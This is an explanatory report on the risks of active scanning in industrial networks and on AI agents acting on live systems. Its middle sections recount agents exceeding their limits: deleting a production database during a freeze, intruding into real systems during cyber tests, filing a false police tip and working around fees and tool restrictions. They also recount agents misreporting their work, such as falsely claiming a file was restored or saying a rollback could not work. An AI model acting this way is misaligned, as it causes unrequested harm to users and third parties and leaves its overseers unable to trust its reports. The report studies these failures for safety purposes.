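Engineers still disagree about how risky active scanning is. *You can pen test OT networks without breaking them*, by Pen Test Partners, a firm that sells such tests, calls the belief that any scan will take down a factory a "massive oversimplification." *Impact Of Active Scanning On The Industrial Control Networks* (2021), a paper from a student conference in Brno, warns that scanning tools can have a critical effect on industrial devices. SANS, one of the organizations behind the earlier warnings, has since published its own research on the question. *Can Open-Source Tools Be Used to Safely Scan a Modern ICS Environment?* (Tanski, 2023) examines the long-standing belief that active scanning of industrial networks is exceptionally risky. *ICS Asset Inventory* (Wilson, 2026) investigates what the alternative, passive monitoring, can and cannot reveal on its own about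 one model of Siemens PLC.

NREL, a US government laboratory, tested runZero's scanner, which sends only messages that follow internet standards, limits how fast it sends them to each device and makes special provisions for equipment known to be fragile (*Clean Energy Cybersecurity Accelerator*, 2024). The laboratory built a small solar plant, a substation and a control center with 13 OT devices. It tried a conservative, a default and an in-depth scan, and ran each test five times. None of the scans disturbed the devices or the process they were running.

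However, the scanner did not reach all 13 devices. Three older relays were connected by serial cable behind another device and had no network address, so only ten seem to have received the traffic. If the true failure rate were as high as 26%, all ten would still survive about one time in 20. The repeated runs make it less likely that the scan would stop these devices on another day, but they don't show how other models would respond. NREL cautions that the results are "not universally generalizable."

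CERN's recent experience has been worse. An article in CERN's *Computer Security* series, abridged from Lüders (2025), *20 years (trying to) securing controls*, describes penetration tests of many kinds of control systems and connected devices. Custom-made circuit boards for fast feedback control "completely broke down and stopped working" when they received malformed or inappropriate messages, and in some cases staff had to reload the firmware before the boards would start again. That would be a high-impact failure on the US laboratories' scale, worse than the relay's.

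The article does not give the number of boards or the share that failed, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Malformed messages are also harsher than most scans. But the boards were custom-made, so a list of commercial products that have passed a scanning test would not have included them. Many plants have some equipment that was built or modified for one site and that nobody else will have tested.

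## What AI agents have done on live systems

As of December 2026, no AI agent appears to have been publicly reported to have disrupted industrial or medical equipment. This is only mildly reassuring, because plants and hospitals have little reason to publicize their failures and probably don't give agents much direct access to such equipment yet. The documented damage is to databases, websites, cloud accounts and other organizations' computers. Several of these cases began with a routine task that nobody expected to do harm, much as the scanning accidents in industry did.

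### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. He had worked with the agent for nine days and kept both the app and its database on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post that quotes Fast Company's coverage. The project was under a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with its records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

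The only evidence of why the agent did so is what it wrote afterwards. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also rated the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. But a language model generates such an explanation from the conversation so far, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. One guess is that the agent took the empty results for a fault and tried to repair it.

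The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, would not work. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back, though the Alicante post credits Replit with the recovery. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also covers database changes. The deletion was therefore reversible, but the loss could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent and started again from scratch.

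Lemkin blamed a tool that "ignores all orders," and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, largely accepted the blame. Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible." Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These changes suggest that the freeze was little more than an instruction and that nothing prevented the agent from breaking it. Lemkin later told Nolan that with more experience he would probably have had the same problems, but would have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

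### A production patch and a cloud bill

Most failures of this kind get much less attention. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected hundreds of them from bug reports by users of coding agents and described two in some detail.

In one incident from September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to patch a web service in production. The developer told it to add new code and not to modify existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service would not start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely claimed that it had restored the file and that a comparison with the old version showed no changes.

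The agent had also added a software library without checking whether it would run on the platform hosting the service. The library did not run there, and the service was down until the developer did an emergency rollback. Unlike the change to the configuration file, this addition was arguably within the rules, since the developer had allowed new code. A stricter ban on modifying files might have prevented the first failure but not the second. To prevent the second, the agent would have had to know whether the platform could run the library, which was not in its instructions.

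In the other case, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent did not check how much data there was, what the services cost or what the developer already had. It picked a database meant for large enterprises, at $375 a month, and duplicated several existing services. Nothing crashed, but six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 for a setup that should have cost about $30.

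Anyone who had checked only whether the new services worked would have found nothing wrong. The developer could delete the database at any time, but deleting it would not bring back the money already spent. Both accounts come only from the users' own reports.

### What 547 failure reports can show

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems, where users report bugs and request features. Three language models voted on which issues looked like safety failures, which narrowed the set to 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs without operational consequences, leaving 547. All of these failures happened during normal work, without an attacker.

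The reviewers labeled each failure with its consequences, and one failure could have several:

| Consequence or severity | Failures | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded a system | 411 | 75% |
| Lost data | 170 | 31% |
| Breached security | 101 | 18% |
| High or critical severity | 326 | 60% |

The top grade, critical, meant immediate and irreversible harm, such as deleting 3,000 lines of working code. High meant a severe failure that took a lot of manual work to repair. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that when agents can't complete a task, they often alter their surroundings, suppress errors or claim unsupported success, although it would be safer to stop.

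Like the reports of scanning accidents, the collection leaves out everything that went well, so the 31% doesn't measure how often coding agents lose data. Dividing 547 by 16,586 doesn't give a rate per task either, because the result (3.3%) is a share of complaints and requests.

The sample also overrepresents failures that users notice and care about, so the failures in it are probably more severe than average. But it misses damage that nobody has noticed yet, as it would have missed the cloud bill during the first six months. It also misses systems whose users complain somewhere other than GitHub. Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65% of the failures, but people may use agents for these tasks more than for others.

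### Security tests that reached real computers

The consultants in Duggan's report strayed into a gas utility's control system while testing its office network, and AI agents have made a similar mistake. AI companies test how well their models can break into computers by having them attack a simulated target. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during such tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

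The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online. The task required attacks, but not on the systems the models broke into, so the intrusions were side effects.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such intrusions. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test). The fourth, from January 2026, was in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found no other intrusion as severe. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no chance to reach a real system, so four in 481 million isn't a meaningful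 accident rate.

All four intrusions happened in tests built by the same partner, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes them to how companies arrange such tests rather than to four separate failures by models. This explains how the models got access, but not why they used it. Anthropic's own assessment also faulted the models' reasoning, including a tendency to interpret evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions. The misconfiguration and the reasoning probably both contributed.

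In a later case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which was AISI's standard practice at the time. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

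Nine in 43 is about one run in five, and unlike the GitHub collection, this count includes the runs without an incident. But the rate comes from one hacking exercise, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. An agent updating a spreadsheet has much less reason to look for a way into other people's computers. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

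### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

More ordinary tasks have also gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
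- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that Claude used to fetch web pages

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university and the data to a state agency that charges for it.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the police. On July 18, 2026, its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out the site's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the killings.

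It is debatable whether the task required this. Filling out a form is an obvious example of what people do on a web page, and whoever designed the task had apparently not considered that a random page might belong to a murder investigation. But the designer would certainly not have accepted a false tip as part of the task, so the tip was a side effect on the more useful reading of "required."

The tip did little damage because the police website's records had marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Neither the model nor Anthropic can take credit for that. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model submitted it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives the October 7 date. If investigators had received the tip, they would have had plenty of time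 to act on it.

Anthropic classes most of the behaviors in its report as "persistence," meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. How often this happens is unknown. As Rijo points out, the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed or the share of runs that went wrong.

Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the July intrusions and describes their impact as minimal. That is probably a fair description of the damage, but the damage was small partly because of luck. A model that works around a fee on a state database might also work around a limit that protects a slow machine. Software has no general way to mark which restrictions exist for safety and which only bring in revenue, so an agent that treats any restriction as an obstacle could eventually bypass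 one that prevents harm.

The company had already made changes after the July intrusions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that flags a model's suspicious actions as they happen. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

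After the October findings, Anthropic also began modifying Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably. Anthropic says the tools blocked every case in the report, but this is weak evidence that they would catch a new one, since the company already knew what to look for. Cutting off internet access is more dependable, but it isn't an option for customers who need an agent to work on a live website.

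### Repeating an action after an unclear result

Controlled tests can measure how often agents cause problems, which incident reports don't show. One such test looks at what an agent does when it can't tell whether an action worked. Suppose an agent emails a customer and the connection times out, so the agent doesn't know whether the email was sent. If it sends the email again, the customer may get two copies, and if it gives up, the customer may get none.

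In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injected faults into them. Nine recent models carried out realistic office tasks, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance department. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. An action that took effect twice counted as a duplicate even if the agent later undid one of the two, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice. Li graded 25,930 runs.

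Each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. How well the strongest models followed it depended mainly on what had happened to the first request:

| What happened to the first request | What the agent sees | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It was delayed and took effect later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | A success message | 74% |

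The strongest models handled lost replies well because they checked whether the first request had worked before trying again. Weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of the runs with lost replies. But checking doesn't prevent duplicates when the first request is still on its way. The agent correctly finds that the request hasn't taken effect and sends it again, and then both take effect.

Li proves that checking alone, however careful, cannot solve this problem. The proof compares two situations. In the first, the original request is lost for good, and the agent can complete the task only by sending it again, which it does within some time T. In the second, the original request takes effect after a delay δ. A completed action takes time λ to show up when the agent checks. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees the same thing in both situations until it resends, so an agent that completes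 the task in the first situation will always produce a duplicate in the second.

Waiting longer before resending helps only if someone knows the maximum delay. In one set of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Even waiting an hour per run worked less well than changing the service to accept an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to each request. The service ignores a repeated request if it has already carried out one with the same key. When every service accepted these keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

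In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The coding agent that wrongly reported restoring a file made a similar error, as did Replit's agent when it ruled out a rollback. Anyone who wants to know the state of a live system should check the system itself, because the agent's report may be wrong.

Li's services were simulated office software, and a repeated request never harmed the service itself. Repeating a command on industrial equipment could be either safer or more dangerous. Sending a controller the same set point twice normally has no more effect than sending it once, but repeating a command to dispense a dose could double the dose. Retries also add traffic, so if a controller has stopped replying because it is overloaded, an agent that keeps sending requests may cause it to fail completely.

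### Damaging correct work after a false accusation

People often ask an agent to fix a problem it did not cause. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would then damage work that was already correct. In each of their 365 tasks, an agent completes a piece of work or takes over one that an earlier agent finished, and that work is then wrongly blamed for a later failure. The agent's files contain the reasons for the original work, but the evidence that would show whether it caused the failure is on a remote system the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

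In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error and asks the agent to sort it out. One agent removed the certificate even though it had found that it had no replacement and recognized that the removal would disable secure connections. To measure the damage in such a task, the researchers replay 60 connections to the site, which all succeed with the certificate in place and all fail without it.

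They ran 14 models in Claude Code. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in about 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make the destructive change. Stronger ones often found the evidence supporting the existing work but damaged it anyway, as in the certificate example. Knowing more about a system may therefore not be enough to protect it if the agent gives in to pressure from whoever is asking.

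Agents were more likely to damage work they had just finished than work that came with saved evidence from an earlier session. The software around the model also mattered, since the same model behaved differently in different coding tools. A gate that checked for warning signs before letting changes through reduced the damage by 74%. But it relied on the benchmark's own signals, so a company might not get the same improvement on its own systems.

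Every accusation in this benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would get a perfect score for avoiding harm. On a real system, such an agent would be useless because many complaints are justified. The results do show that an agent's admission of guilt is poor evidence. Replit's agent had deleted the database, as the company confirmed, but it could easily have said it panicked because an angry user seemed to expect that kind of answer.

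### What the developers' own tests measure

AI companies also test models for destructive actions before release and publish the results in a system card. According to hugobowne's notes in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, lists a total failure rate of 0.8% on one such test. The older Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time.

A harder test on the same card produced much higher rates of destructive action, 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators used prefilling, meaning they wrote the beginning of the model's output and let the model continue from there. If that beginning already leads toward a destructive action, the model has to change course, which is harder than making a good choice at the start. Long tasks on live systems can put an agent in a similar position, because an early mistake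 stays in its record of the work and influences what it does next. The prefilled test may therefore be a better guide to how a model behaves after something has gone wrong than the 0.8% figure, which may better reflect its behavior before then.

The card also reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or individual outputs. But a long task can take hundreds of outputs, and a company that generates a million of them could still see almost 100 circumventions. The related Mythos 5 later exceeded its limits in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a hacking exercise with safeguards off. The first figure alone would have given little reason to expect the second, but the two are compatible because Anthropic counted single outputs and AISI counted whole runs.

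## Learning about a system without disturbing it

An AI agent that works on a live system needs to know what is there, and the obvious way to find out is to send queries. Quieter methods can often answer the same questions. Duggan, who reported the robot arm and wafer incidents, also listed alternatives for each step of a network assessment:

| What the tester wants to know | Usual method in an office | Sandia's preferred methods for control systems |
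|---|---|---|
| Which devices are on the network | Ping sweep | Read the switches' address tables, read the routers' configuration files or routing tables, trace the cables, or listen to existing traffic |
| Which services a device offers | Port scan | Check the open ports from the device itself, or scan a duplicate, development or test system |
| Which weaknesses those services have | Vulnerability scan | Read each service's version on the device and look it up in a public list of known flaws, or scan a duplicate, development or test system |

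A switch connects the devices on a local network, and its address table lists the hardware addresses that have recently sent traffic through each socket. A tester who logs in to one switch can learn about dozens of devices without sending any of them a message. The table usually omits devices that haven't sent anything for a while. Tracing cables is slow, but it can find equipment that has no network address at all, such as the three older relays that NREL's scanner couldn't reach.

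Local checks require a login, which uses some of the device's memory and processor time. Helms and colleagues note that scanners that log in need less bandwidth than those that don't. They also detect more, including exact versions, installed patches and software that never uses the network. But not every device allows such a login, and an account that can read settings may also be able to change them.

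Testing a duplicate puts no load on the live system, but the result applies only as far as the two match. A spare controller on a bench may have newer firmware than the live one. It is also probably idle, and CERN found that busy controllers lost communication more often than idle ones.

Duggan expected these methods to make the job "a little harder" but still yield most, if not all, of the same information. But the extra work may be considerable. A SANS guide to asset inventories cites research in which more than half of industrial operators reported spending 20 to 80% of their time finding and validating information about their plant.

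### From existing records to a full scan

There are also choices between Duggan's quiet methods and a full scan. The table below starts with the method that asks least of the device:

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | How it can still do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | What people installed and how they configured it | Undocumented changes and unauthorized devices | Someone acts on an outdated entry |
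| Copied traffic | Which devices communicate, with whom and how | Silent devices, and traffic that never passes the listening point | Copying overloads a switch |
| A read in the device's own protocol | Model, firmware, installed modules | Devices nobody knew to ask, or that use another protocol | A faulty query crashes the device |
| A slow, limited scan | Most devices with a network address, and common services | Unusual services, and devices without an address | Even a few unfamiliar messages stop a fragile device |
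| A full scan | Unexpected services and many known weaknesses | Devices without an address, and weaknesses the scanner has no check for | Heavy load or odd messages stop the device |

According to *We're Doing It The Hard And Wrong Way* (Peterson, 2023), many control systems already hold accurate, current information about most of their devices in a database or configuration file on a management computer. One vendor has built very detailed inventories from such files for years. Someone still has to copy the file, preferably from a backup if the management computer is busy.

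A read in the device's own protocol is a properly formed request for information, much like the requests engineering software sends to a controller. Peterson contrasts this with a vulnerability scanner, which sends many kinds of messages to see what comes back. Langner (2018), whose company sells products that use such reads, goes further and writes that the discovery functions of industrial protocols "do no harm at all," because automation systems use them all the time.

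One of Langner's examples is Profinet, the protocol in which a single discovery query stopped Rapid7's Beckhoff controllers. That query contained a value that no engineering tool would have sent, so Langner may well be right about the queries that plants use every day, though the claim doesn't extend to newly written ones.

A device with well-written software rejects requests it doesn't support. In *Real time asset inventory in ICS* (Mytilinaios, 2021), a virtual PLC rejected two kinds of identification request and kept running. But the virtual PLC was modern software on an ordinary computer, so the test is weak evidence of how old hardware would behave.

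The order in the table is therefore only a rough guide to danger. One bad query can do more damage than thousands of good ones, and a scan's label may not show how much traffic it sends. NREL's conservative scan sent more data over every part of the test network than the default scan, and finished sooner. It was conservative mainly in the kinds of message it used. An engineer worried about a slow network rather than fragile software would have to limit the sending rate separately.

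### How passive monitoring works

Passive monitoring usually uses a copy of the network traffic. With port mirroring, a switch sends a copy of each message to a spare port, where a computer analyzes it. A tap copies the traffic using separate hardware on the cable. The analysis software records the addresses, identifies the protocol and extracts any useful details in the message, such as a model number.

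Some messages go to every device on a network segment, so a listener receives them without any copying. *Efficient Passive ICS Device Discovery and Identification by MAC Address Correlation* (2019) uses the address lookups that devices broadcast. Each lookup contains the sender's hardware address, and the first part of that address normally identifies the manufacturer.

*Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) describes taps and mirroring as having "zero network overhead." This is true of an installed tap, though installing one usually means unplugging a cable. It is less certain for mirroring. Cisco's product documentation warns that mirroring can use a lot of a switch's processing power, and that a congested switch will probably drop some of the copies. The listener then misses some traffic just when the network is in trouble. The risk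 is serious enough that Behrens (2020), in *Industrial Traffic Collection*, gave a method for calculating how collecting traffic could affect production.

### What passive monitoring misses

NREL tested the same product with passive monitoring alone and with active scans, on a network with 33 devices. Of these, 13 were OT devices and the rest were ordinary computers, switches and firewalls. The counts of OT devices below come from NREL's device lists:

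| What the product identified | Passive monitoring for 30 minutes | Conservative active scan, about 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 23 of 33 | 30 of 33 |
| OT devices | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Operating systems | 1 | 24 |
| Operating system versions | 0 | 20 |

Passive monitoring missed ten devices. Four sent no traffic during the test, including a relay and a security gateway. Two were switches, which pass on other devices' messages without adding anything recognizable. Another relay communicated only with a controller on its own side of the listening point. The last three were the relays without network addresses, which the active scans also missed. Passive monitoring also listed one firewall as three devices, because it detected three addresses and could not link them to a single device.

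The active scan's advantage in detail is smaller than it looks, because 19 of the 20 operating system versions it found belonged to ordinary computers and network equipment. Only one belonged to an OT device, a battery system. The scan did find three OT devices that passive monitoring had missed, and it recognized some industrial protocols, but identifying the exact software on the relays would have required another method. The in-depth scan did no better on any of these measures, so there was little reason to run it on this network.

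Passive products had similar trouble with traffic from a real pipeline company. *ASSET IDENTIFICATION AND INVENTORY* (Peterson, 2018) describes a contest in which three products analyzed the same recordings. They found roughly 750 devices by network address, but identified the type of only about 350 and the operating system or firmware version of about 60. None listed the Siemens PLCs at the company's tank farms, because the recordings did not include the traffic going there.

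The products have probably improved since 2018, but they still can't analyze traffic they don't receive. Cisco's *Gaining Visibility into Industrial Networks at Scale Solution Brief* explains that most industrial traffic stays behind the switch nearest the machines, so a listener at a central switch receives very little of it. Cisco sells switches and has an interest in monitoring at every switch, but the missing PLCs and NREL's missing relay both support its claim.

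Listening for longer may not help much. In NREL's test, every device that communicated regularly did so at least several times a minute, so half an hour was more than enough to detect those devices. *Longitudinal Behavioural Analysis of Industrial IoT Network Traffic Using Passive Monitoring* (2026) recorded traffic on a factory production line for three months and found highly deterministic communication patterns. Peterson observes that industrial traffic varies little except during maintenance or an incident. Recording on a maintenance day may therefore reveal more than recording for several ordinary weeks.

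Dragos, which sells monitoring products, says some devices send little or no data in normal operation, including backup controllers, standby equipment and newly installed devices. A backup controller may stay silent until the main one fails, so no one may notice until then that it is missing from the inventory.

Vendors and researchers still disagree about whether passive monitoring is enough. Wilson's SANS study compares passive and active methods on one controller, the Siemens S7-1200, using a procedure that others can repeat on other models. Engineers can use the results to learn what to expect from that controller, but not to decide whether passive monitoring is enough for a whole plant.

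S7-1200 controllers are hard to monitor passively. Tenable, which sells both passive and active monitoring products, explains that these controllers don't announce themselves and become more visible only when an engineering computer or another device contacts them. Their protocol is also encrypted, which hides even more. Encryption protects a plant against eavesdroppers, but as more equipment adopts it, passive monitoring will probably reveal less.

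### The case for active methods

A plant can't update or replace a device it doesn't know it has. To test whether a scanner would notice changes, NREL connected a small computer to the substation network to imitate an intruder's device, and plugged in a printer where the rules did not allow one. The scan found both. NREL did not repeat the test with passive monitoring alone, which would have had nothing to detect if an intruder's device only listened.

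Passive monitoring can find unauthorized devices, as long as they communicate. Research from SANS compared live traffic with a documented inventory and detected undocumented addresses and services without sending anything. It identified software less reliably, because that depends on devices sending their software versions in readable text. Peterson considers passive monitoring the worst way to build an inventory but still recommends it for noticing when something new appears. A plant could monitor traffic continuously, compare the results with its records and query only the devices that don't match.

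Software versions matter because many attacks exploit known flaws in old firmware. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States, including the S7-1200. Its first recommendation was to inventory these controllers immediately and verify their firmware versions. A plant with poor records might not be able to do that just by listening to network traffic.

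Helms and colleagues add that an active scan shows a network as an attacker would see it, including the easiest way in. Scanning adds risk even if an attacker will probe the network anyway, because the attacker may never get past the firewall, whereas a scan that the plant runs itself is certain to reach the devices. The plant may still be better off scanning, because it can choose when to do it. It can scan during a planned shutdown, which an attacker would be unlikely to wait for, and find out which devices are fragile while staff are standing by and a crash would do little harm.

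Commercial interests have affected both sides of this debate. Peterson recalls that from 2016 to 2020, vendors of passive products publicly called active methods dangerous, but admitted in private that they could send requests safely and learn much more. Most of these vendors now offer active methods as an option, so neither their earlier warnings nor their current assurances are strong evidence about whether those methods are safe.

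### Reading without side effects

An AI agent should likewise start with manuals, network diagrams, configuration files and logs, and query the system only when these don't contain the answer. Language models are well suited to this because they can read large amounts of inconsistent text quickly. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, agents wrongly undid work even though their files contained the reasons for it.

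*Asset Discovery in Critical Infrastructures* (Coppolino, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which several specialized language models identify industrial devices. The prototype combines passive monitoring and limited active scans with physical sensors that pick up sound and electromagnetic signals. A microphone near a motor, for example, can help identify the equipment without using the network.

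The prototype also feeds the models' findings back to improve how it collects data. Coppolino and colleagues list the ability to write new discovery queries for unfamiliar devices as one advantage of language models. On a live system this is also dangerous, because a model may guess a field wrong, as Rapid7's researcher did. An agent would be safer choosing from queries that someone has already tried on the same device model and firmware.

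Improvised queries can cause trouble even if the device handles them well. The US agencies found that attackers disguised their AI-generated scripts as monitoring tools. They advised plants to watch for connections from computers other than engineering workstations and for scans that try one address after another. An agent that writes its own monitoring script could look like one of these attackers. If the staff respond by disconnecting part of the network, the agent has caused a side effect even though nothing crashed.

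Reading data can also do harm in ordinary office software. Suppose a manager asks an agent how many customers have ordered the same product twice. The agent runs a database query that changes no records, but the table has 200 million rows and no suitable index (a sorted list that lets the database find rows quickly), so the database has to read the whole table from disk. Customers' orders need the same disk and memory, so the online shop slows down or stops accepting payments.

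The agent could have run the query on a replica, a separate copy the company keeps for reports, much as Duggan recommends scanning a duplicate. Most databases can also estimate how much work a query needs without running it. A time limit helps too, because it stops a bad query after a few seconds rather than an hour.

On the web, a request that looks like a read may change data. By convention, opening a link only fetches a page, and programs use a different type of request to make changes. But some programmers build pages on which an ordinary link deletes a record, confirms a booking or cancels a subscription. A person would see the word "delete" and not click, but an agent that opens every link to find out what a site contains might delete all the records on the page. Read-only permission doesn't prevent this if it allows the type of request that the link sends.

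### When a query is worth the risk

Duggan recommends asking first why a test is necessary, and whether it would be likely to find the weaknesses that matter. Decision theory turns this into a rule: send a query, or probe, only if the expected value of the answer exceeds the expected harm. If V is the value of the answer, p the probability that the probe causes a failure and H the cost of that failure, the condition is

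V > p × H

An answer has value only if it could change what someone does. Its value, V, is the expected loss from the best decision without the answer, minus the expected loss from deciding after getting it. If the answer couldn't change the decision, V is zero and even a small risk is too much. This rules out queries that an agent sends just in case the information is useful.

Suppose a controller's old firmware has a serious flaw, and the staff think there is a 30% chance that theirs has it. An upgrade costs $5,000, and attacks on an unfixed flaw would cause an expected loss of $40,000. Without more information, the staff should upgrade, since $5,000 is less than 30% of $40,000, or $12,000. If they knew the version, they would upgrade only when necessary, at an expected cost of 30% of $5,000, or $1,500. Knowing the version is therefore worth $3,500.

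Now suppose that a crash would stop production and cost $200,000. The probe is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 1.75%, because 1.75% of $200,000 is $3,500. If the staff estimated that chance from the one failure in 38 devices from the US laboratories, the expected harm would be about $5,300 and they should not probe. But that estimate is very rough, and the true rate could easily be above or below 1.75%.

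The staff may be able to avoid this risk. If a configuration file already records the version, they would learn nothing new from the probe, so V is zero. They could also wait for a planned shutdown, check the version then and upgrade only if necessary. If a crash during the shutdown would cost $2,000 for a restart and some checks, the expected harm is only about $50, even at a failure rate of one in 38.

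In practice, p is the hardest number to find. *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022) found no detailed information on whether the individual tools it studied could query OT devices safely. H is easier to estimate, but only for someone who knows what the device controls. If a failure could injure a person, as the robot arm could have, H should not be measured in money, and someone responsible for safety should decide.

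The number of devices also matters. If a plant has 20 identical controllers, sending a query to all of them could stop all 20. The expected harm is about 20 times that of querying one, but the agent may learn little more, because controllers bought together often have the same firmware. It makes sense to query one first, ideally a spare that isn't controlling anything.

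## Recognizing a fragile or live system

An agent that wants to query a spare controller rather than a working one has to know which is which. It needs to find out whether a system is live, whether it is fragile, and what depends on it. These are separate questions, and the answer to one says little about the others:

| System | Live? | Fragile? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police web form that received Claude's false tip | Yes | Probably not | Murder investigations |
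| The used controllers on Rapid7's test bench | No | Yes | Nothing outside the bench |
| The motor drive in the car factory, during maintenance | Not at that moment | Yes | Production, once the line restarts |
| A backup controller on standby | Yes, though it looks idle | Unknown | The whole process, if the main controller fails |

The hardest thing to find out about a system is often what depends on it, because that information is outside the system. Rapid7's *Medical Device Security, Part 2* advises hospital testers to ask whether a test system connects to any production components. If it does, a mistake in the test system may affect patients.

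An agent can also confuse staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, with production, the live system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in staging when it deleted the production database and its backups.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether agents are more careful when more is at stake. They gave 69 kinds of maintenance task, in 2,208 wordings, to five combinations of model and coding tool. Half of the wordings placed the task on a contained system, and the other half placed it on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. They sometimes asked which file or service the user meant, but they rarely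 asked a question because of the danger alone.

These tests changed only the wording, not the files or tools, so the agents may have found little else to confirm that a system was in production. The models were also not among the strongest of 2026. But the agents did worst on systems that control many others, such as those that route traffic or raise alerts. They went beyond the task in 60 to 77% of runs on those systems, compared with at most 38% elsewhere.

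### Evidence that needs no contact

An agent can learn a good deal before it sends a device anything, but each kind of evidence can mislead:

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Asset list | What the device is and who owns it | Somebody put a listed spare into service and didn't update the list |
| Network name | Location, purpose, test or production | A device keeps "test" in its name after the test ends |
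| Maker code in the hardware address | Who made the network hardware | The code belongs to the supplier of a network module, or to a company that makes both controllers and office equipment |
| Industrial protocol in observed traffic | The device controls equipment, or communicates with something that does | An ordinary PC with an operator's screen uses the same protocol, and a silent controller shows none |
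| Maintenance schedule | When the device is out of use | The work is late, or people are standing next to the machines |

Maintenance windows are usually the best time for a risky query, but some danger remains. The robot arm in the Sandia report had been in standby before it swung, and a person was in the room. For hospitals, Rapid7 recommends testing during scheduled maintenance and making sure no patient is connected to the device. It also suggests finding out who deployed the system and whom the clinicians call when it fails. Those people may know that a device is in use even if every record lists it as unused.

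An agent has good reason to hold back if a system uses an industrial protocol, but it shouldn't go ahead just because a system doesn't use one. Names are also better evidence that a system is live than that it is safe to change. If a machine's name contains "production," the agent should probably treat the machine as live, since few people would give that name to a test machine. If the name contains "test," the agent needs further evidence, such as confirmation from the owner or a recent configuration file.

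### Signs of fragility

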